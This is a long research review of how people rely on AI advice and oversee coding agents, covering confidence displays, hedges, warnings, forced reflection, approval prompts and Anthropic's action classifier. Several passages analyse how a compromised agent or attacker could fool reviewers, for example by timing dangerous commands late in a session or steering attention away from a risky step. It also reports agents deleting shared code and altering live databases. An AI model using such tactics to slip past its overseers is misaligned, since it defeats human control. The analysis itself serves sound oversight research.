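An assistant can express uncertainty as a number, as a label or colour, or in a verbal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". People disagree about what the numbers mean, even though they look precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI tools for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

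Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. About four in five also saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase such as "plant experts agree".

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. There was no sign that the signal worked differently on right and wrong answers, and its form made no significant difference to the ratings. Participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment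 doesn't show whether they would have acted on the answer.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured what people did with an AI's answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*, an early experiment on verbal hedges. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on only half the questions. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, using first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but") for one group and impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but") for the other.

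People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%.

An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The last column of the table gives d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart, calculated from the published percentages. It covers all the answers, not just initial disagreements, so it isn't comparable with the figure for the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed.

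| Group and type of answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

Within each group, adding a hedge made people follow fewer answers, both right and wrong. It barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) in the first-person group and lowered it in the impersonal group. This is unsurprising, because a hedge placed at random carries no information about whether the answer is right.

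The first-person group also did better than the group without hedges on answers that had no hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made these people more careful in general, or the groups may have differed by chance. A hedge can also improve decisions by prompting people to look for the answer elsewhere. People in the first-person group said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with a hedge and 23% of those without.

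Half of the AI's answers were wrong, which favoured any remedy that made people more suspicious. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, adding hedges at random would have lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points for first-person hedges and about 10 for impersonal ones. With a reliable assistant, hedges are useful only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

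### What models know and what users think they know

Language models have some information about which of their answers are wrong, but their normal wording doesn't convey it well. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

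With the models' normal explanations, people generally overestimated the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

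People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in answers with only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (54%) than with a bare statement (57%). An attacker could therefore make a wrong answer more believable by lengthening the explanation.

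Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. To simulate an honest system, they kept only responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence. People's confidence then followed the models' accuracy more closely and, unlike with the random hedges, they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, the matched wording did not improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects and gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Recognising that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one or decline to act.

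Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. This is likely because developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and Zhou and colleagues found that people in such datasets preferred answers without expressions of uncertainty. These results describe models from 2024 or earlier, so the error rate may not apply to current ones.

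### A traffic light for doctors

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues published in June 2026, is the most relevant test of a confidence display with professionals. In the trial, 72 physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the patients. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second was a numerical rating of the recommendation for that patient, shown with a red, orange or green light.

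According to the trial's registry entry, written before the trial began, the plan was for three other models to help set the light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three gave 100%, and orange otherwise.

Reviewers who didn't know which group they were marking scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. A gain of 7.6 points would be substantial, since planted errors lowered scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial.

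That score combines the cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the cues affected each kind. If they made no difference when the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. They could also have made doctors reject some good advice, in which case the gain on wrong advice was larger. Half the recommendations contained errors, so general suspicion would have helped more in this trial than it would with an assistant that is usually right. The treatment group always saw both cues, so the trial can't show what each one did alone.

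### General and specific warnings

A general disclaimer, such as a notice that the assistant can make mistakes, doesn't show which answers are wrong, but it can still help if it makes people read more carefully. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer with two other remedies on two difficult question-answering tasks. The disclaimer was the most effective at getting people to rely on the AI when they should, without significantly slowing them down, but it had this benefit only on the task that used questions from the US law-school admission test. Highlighting the words the model was unsure about reduced only over-reliance, and people took longer.

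Permanent disclaimers may stop working because, as *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes, people who repeatedly see similar warnings start to treat them as background text. The paper also suggests that people may take a warning that an answer could be incomplete as a sign of honesty, which would increase their trust. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees reacted in roughly this way, seeing a low-confidence label as evidence that the company was at least trying to be open.

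Making a warning more specific doesn't necessarily make it more effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label. The others saw a banner above the conversation with one of three warnings:

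- that they were talking to an AI
- that the AI was sycophantic
- that the AI was sycophantic and what effect this could have.

The first warning had no significant effect on what people thought of the AI. The two specific warnings made people see it as less objective, and the strongest warning slightly lowered their opinion of the quality of its responses (d = −0.14). But the warnings had only a limited effect on how far people accepted its advice.

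The banner stayed the same throughout the conversation, so people couldn't use it to identify which sentences to doubt. By contrast, the labels that Smith and colleagues put on each manipulative reply greatly reduced how far people's beliefs moved. Timing and detail may explain the difference, and Li's comparison of a disclaimer with an alert at the moment of danger is consistent with this. However, these experiments used different assistants and topics. To settle the question, researchers would need to give people the same warning about the same advice at different times, and count how often they accept right and wrong advice.

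### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in a 2021 experiment that later research on forcing builds on. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

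Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, either alone or with a percentage showing how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The percentage made no significant difference. The others used one of three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** they made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- **On request:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
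- **Wait:** they saw the suggestion after a delay of 30 seconds.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to reflect reduced over-reliance on the AI by 16 percentage points, and none was significantly better than another. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still found the right ingredient much less often than people without AI.

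Forced reflection did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals, which suggests that people also rejected some good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who were made to reflect found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. That would mean d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Forced reflection therefore seems to have made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, as well as more reluctant to accept suggestions.

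People found the forcing designs more complicated. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses an interface by asking its users may therefore choose one that protects them poorly.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. It reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% in that group, while the fall from 50% to 37% among the others was not significant. But when the AI was wrong, forcing increased how often people found the right ingredient by a similar amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence that only one group benefits is weaker than their conclusion implies. The people who enjoyed effortful thinking also disliked the forcing designs more than the others did.

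Later research supports having people answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which doctors and members of the public deferred more to a language model if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Doctors deferred especially strongly when they saw its explanation first.

Other tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, withholding the model's direct answer reduced over-reliance but took more time and didn't help people rely on the model when they should.

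Agents pose a different problem because people often have to approve a whole plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

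Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. It reduced over-reliance significantly more than the question about changing a step, but neither question, nor the two together, reduced it significantly compared with no question. Participants considered the question about changing a step more helpful.

The adjusted analysis makes the result harder to interpret because it reverses the ranking, and the people who had to identify assumptions become the least accurate. Open-minded thinkers were also less accurate, which is surprising. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, in which case the adjusted analysis would favour the question about assumptions. As published, the experiment doesn't show that either question works.

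### Confidence signals under attack

A confidence display helps against an attack only if the attacker can't set it and it changes when the assistant is compromised. An attacker who controls what the assistant writes can also control its verbal hedges. The attacker can leave hedges out of false answers, which may work better if honest answers have trained people to expect them. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Kim and colleagues also warn that bad actors could add hedges to make false claims more persuasive.

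A confidence score calculated from the model's probabilities is harder for an attacker to dictate, but it may fail the second condition. It measures the probability the model assigns to its answer given the text it has read. If the only phone number on a page is a scammer's, the score for that number may be very high. This is an inference from how such scores work, not an experimental result.

A display that helps users catch accidental errors could make attacks easier. Suppose a user checks 30% of an assistant's answers at random and catches every error in the answers they check. The company then adds a red light that appears on 70% of accidental errors and 10% of correct answers. The user now checks every answer with a red light and only 5% of the rest, so the share of accidental errors they catch rises from 30% to 71.5%. But if errors planted by an attacker trigger the light no more often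 than correct answers do, the share of planted errors the user catches falls from 30% to at most 14.5%.

The traffic light in the doctors' trial has an advantage here because its ratings came from models outside the assistant. The researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, much as an attacker might, but had no reason to corrupt the models that rated them. A real attacker could look for errors that those models also miss, and a false document could mislead any model that read it. One of the three rating models had also given the advice.

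Another weakness is that averaging the ratings can hide disagreement between the models. If the assistant's usual accuracy is 80% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 95% and 60%, the average is 83% and the light is orange, even though one rating is far below the usual accuracy. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement, but would probably cause more false alarms.

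### Warnings and forced reflection under attack

An attacker who controls only the assistant can't remove a fixed disclaimer that the interface displays separately from the assistant's answers. But the disclaimer looks the same before and after an attack, so it gives people no new reason to check the answers. A specific warning can give them a reason if another system detects the attack.

Forced reflection doesn't need to detect anything, because an attacker can't influence an answer that people give before they see the advice. The assistant can still talk them out of that answer afterwards. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues always answered first, yet GPT-5 still persuaded most of them when its advice on the last question was wrong. These participants had no source of their own to check. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulation in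 longer conversations.

If a compromised assistant writes the questions meant to make people think, it could direct their attention to harmless assumptions and away from the dangerous one. A fixed template avoids this problem, but it may be too general to point to the step that matters. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions about a plan's assumptions and a fixed template for the questions about changing a step.

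## Does approving an agent's actions one by one stop the harmful ones?

Approving an agent's actions one by one stops some harmful ones, but it is unreliable when people see many prompts. In the largest test, people refused only about one dangerous command in seven. People did much better in a short session with plainly worded requests.

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a single action, such as running a command or deleting a file, before the agent takes it. If an attacker has compromised the agent, the prompt may be the user's last chance to prevent harm. It protects users only if they read it and can tell what the action would do.

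### Getting used to warnings

Habituation is a weaker response to something after repeated exposure. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-scan experiment in which activity in people's visual areas dropped by the second showing of a security warning and kept dropping with further repetitions. The drop was larger for security warnings than for ordinary software. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes another study, in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. A shorter look can be reasonable when someone has already read the message, but it is a lapse when the same box contains a new request.

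*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for longer. In the first experiment, which combined brain scans with eye tracking, attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week and recovered only partly between days. In the second, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. By the end they heeded the warnings much less, but the decline was far slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU News, from the researchers' university, reports that these small changes made people heed the warnings 20% more of the time.

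*When information security depends on font size* points out that habituation can also affect warnings a person has never seen before if they look like familiar notifications. This is a particular problem for agents, whose prompts usually look alike even when the actions differ. None of these experiments involved agents, but a coding agent can show dozens of prompts in one session, nearly all for harmless actions, so people may stop reading them sooner than they stop reading phone warnings.

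Changing a prompt's appearance may make people look at it, but they also need to understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but even a careful reader can't judge it from the prompt alone, because approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

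### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five harmful actions. One user refuses all five, along with 25 harmless actions they didn't want. Another refuses 30 harmless actions and allows all five harmful ones. Both users approve 97% of the prompts. The rise from 93% is also hard to interpret, because the agent and its users may both have changed between March and August.

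The rejected plans show that Claude Code's users are willing to say no. But a plan covers many choices, and people can reject it just because they prefer another approach. We therefore can't infer from the 39% figure how many individual actions they should have refused.

Reading every prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose someone receives 200 prompts a day and needs 15 seconds to read each one properly, or 50 minutes in total. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, they will see one about every 50 working days, after about 42 hours of reading. That much reading is worthwhile only if the harm would be serious.

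Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The approval rate doesn't count actions these settings allowed without a prompt.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

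However, 76.6% of people in the same survey said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but an attacker may only need the agent to read something, such as a file of passwords. Most also said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, but to refuse, they would have to recognise from the approval prompt that a file was sensitive.

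Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a statistically significant difference. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code it writes.

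Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The developers reported their own habits, and the data don't show how many harmful actions they approved.

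### A dangerous command among routine ones

An organisation can test whether approvals work by giving its reviewers a harmful request and seeing who rejects it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests, in which the system blocks the test action before it can do damage. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

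Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

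Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that determines whether to block an action in Claude Code's auto mode without asking the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic published enough detail to calculate how far the testers' refusals and the classifier's blocks overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
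| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone, even though the testers had to answer a prompt in every case.

The testers caught six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if all 1,053 cases were independent, but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Perhaps the danger in some commands was harder for both people and software to detect. A company that assumed the two checks were independent would expect 9.5% of dangerous commands to pass both, but 10.4% did.

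The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. An attacker who could choose the timing would therefore have good reason to wait until late in a session. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all Claude Code's permission prompts, so 5% is very low for clearly dangerous commands, although the two figures describe different people.

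The decline looks like habituation, but testers may instead have grown tired or learned that the prompts were nearly always harmless. Unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who saw it late may also have differed from the others, for example by clicking through prompts faster.

The 13.6% may be too high or too low for real work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to read closely than a developer whose company's data is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, and a real attacker would try to make a dangerous command look ordinary. Anthropic also didn't publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the result doesn't show whether people recognised the danger or just refused more commands of every kind.

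Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It makes the classifier, and it published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default on several of its plans. It also chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, though none of this makes the counts wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

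### When people refuse more

An independent experiment had a much better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

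The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. If they had judged actions the same way but only one in 1,000 had been unrequested, they would have approved about 94% of all prompts, close to Anthropic's figure for March, while still blocking most of the unrequested actions.

Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, and each described in plain language the data, recipient or amount of money involved. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants often had reason to say no. The kinds of action also differed. Most people (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that many users might welcome. Excluding that call, the blocking rate was about 68%.

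For another 44 people, an automated reviewer decided which actions needed their approval. The prompts described each action without recommending a decision. The reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved them 46% of the time.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected. But the comparison with the other groups is less reliable, because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

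### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, based on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

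This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody randomly assigned the sessions to a mode. For instance, people may have used manual approval for riskier projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been more common with auto mode across all sessions.

### Watching instead of approving

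Someone who approves everything may still be supervising the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result afterwards.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent work. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong,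 and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

This is good evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* gives the rise less weight, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but stayed below 10% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. It also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before releasing it.

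In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may be partly because risky commands are rarer.

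Independent records also show users actively responding to what agents do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. Pushing back can improve the work, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a private file to a stranger.

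Watching an agent work can prevent some manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites containing dark patterns, designs that trick users into choices they didn't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when supervising an agent, mainly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen at the same time. Eight described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

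People are also likely to miss problems that produce no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had heard beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

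In another two tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the renewed vigilance seems to have been brief.

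## What kinds of oversight work when people tend to agree with the agent?

Oversight is most reliable when it doesn't depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. Limits on what an agent can do protect even a user who approves everything, and separate software can check risky actions before they happen. People oversee an agent better when they are asked to make only a few important decisions, provided they have evidence the agent can't alter. Researchers have tested hardly any of these designs against real attacks, so the case for them rests mostly on related experiments and on how the designs work.

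### How much people can read

Human review has to fit into people's working hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that agents' working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that engineers and researchers, reading 250 words a minute, would have needed 424 hours a week, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. If they read for ten hours a week, they would cover about 2% of the text.

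People don't need to read most of what an agent produces, but they have to decide which parts matter. If they rely on the agent's summary, a compromised agent can steer them away from the harmful part. Even honest agents are poor at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

Waiting for people also slows agents down. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in one company's Claude sessions waiting for human input. A company in that position will want to remove approvals, so it needs to know which ones prevent the most harm.

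### Limited permissions and reversible actions

If an agent has no access to the payment system, an attacker can't use it to make a payment, however much the user trusts it. The evidence for limiting access comes from how computers enforce permissions, so it doesn't depend on experiments with people. Incidents in Anthropic's internal log show where limits would help. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a live database.

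Confining an agent to a sandbox, an isolated space, makes it less useful and adds work. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but hard to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss from a mistake. In the earlier example about when to check, an uncaught error caused a loss of 1,000, and checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 0.625%. If restoring a backup cuts the loss to 50, that threshold rises to 12.5%, and people can leave many more actions unchecked. But somebody still has to discover the mistake while the backup exists, and a backup can't undo sending a password to a stranger, so actions that disclose information need limits set in advance.

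### Fewer decisions, about plans

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual actions, so they seem more willing to disagree about what an agent should do than about each step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. When people review a plan, they are therefore judging things they are already thinking about.

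Asking for approval less often should also slow habituation, but that alone may not help much, because Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The main weakness of plan review is that users approve the plan before the agent acts, so the review can't catch a planted instruction that the agent reads later. Reviewers can also miss errors in the plan itself, and the questions that Ghosh and colleagues tested didn't reliably help. An organisation that has people review plans still needs some other check on the agent's actions.

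### Judging before seeing the agent's view

The experiments on cognitive forcing somewhat support having people judge first, although participants still accepted many wrong suggestions. Berger and colleagues' comparison also favoured combining independent judgements from people and an AI.

However, the person has to do at least part of the task, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. An organisation could limit this extra work by asking for an independent judgement in every high-stakes case and in a random 5% of the rest. The random sample would also show how often people and the agent disagree when neither has influenced the other.

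Two reviewers may make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 60% of harmful recommendations. If their judgements are independent, 36% get past both. If they are convinced by the same ones, 60% still get through. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original material, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

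### Evidence and confirmation outside the agent's control

The maze experiments suggest that people will use evidence the agent can't alter, such as an account number taken directly from company records, if it is easy to check. But someone has to build and protect a separate connection to those records, and many tasks, such as summarizing an unfamiliar subject, have no trusted record to compare with.

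Confirming an action outside the agent's interface lets people base their decision on information that didn't come from the agent. If a user approves a payment in the bank's own app, the app can show the real amount and recipient, regardless of what the agent wrote. Before changing a supplier's bank details, an employee can call the supplier at a number from an old contract.

There is little direct evidence for outside confirmation. In the fraud against Marcia Hannon, American Express blocked a charge that she had already approved. This is only one case, but it shows that a separate check can work even after a fraudster has persuaded the victim. The cost depends on how often people have to confirm. Suppose a call costs 20 in staff time and catches 95% of fraudulent changes to bank details, each of which would otherwise lose 50,000. Calling is worthwhile if more than about one change in 2,400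 is fraudulent. Calling about every routine payment would cost far more, and the calls might become as automatic as clicking "approve".

### Planted test errors

Airport screening software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the item wasn't real. This lets the airport measure vigilance without waiting for a real weapon. An organisation can test its reviewers in the same way by planting requests that look harmful, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands or the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues mention.

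Anthropic's result shows that such tests can reveal a serious weakness, but there is less evidence that they make people more careful. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure, but the effect seemed to fade quickly. Tests might therefore have to be frequent to keep people alert.

An organisation needs up to 100 tests to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often reviewers refuse harmful requests. At one test per reviewer each week, that would take nearly two years for one reviewer but five weeks for a team of 20. Reviewers should also see comparable harmless requests, to show whether they are suspicious of requests in general.

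Tests also use up reviewers' attention. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the organisation adds one test per 1,000 requests, about ten of every eleven harmful-looking requests will be tests. Reviewers might then stop reporting suspicious requests because they assume each one is a test. The results also apply only to errors like those in the tests, so a reassuring score on crude errors would be little evidence that reviewers can catch a skilled attacker.

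### Anthropic's action classifier

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code combines several of these ideas. The agent can read files and edit its current project without a separate check, partly because the developer can review and undo the edits using version control, which stores earlier copies of the code. Shell commands, web requests and most actions outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

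The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't try to persuade the classifier, for example by claiming the user has already agreed. Instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier either. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the material looks like an attack.

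Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the material the agent had read, but it did worse on a test of overreaching actions. Showing it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Even with the chosen design, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

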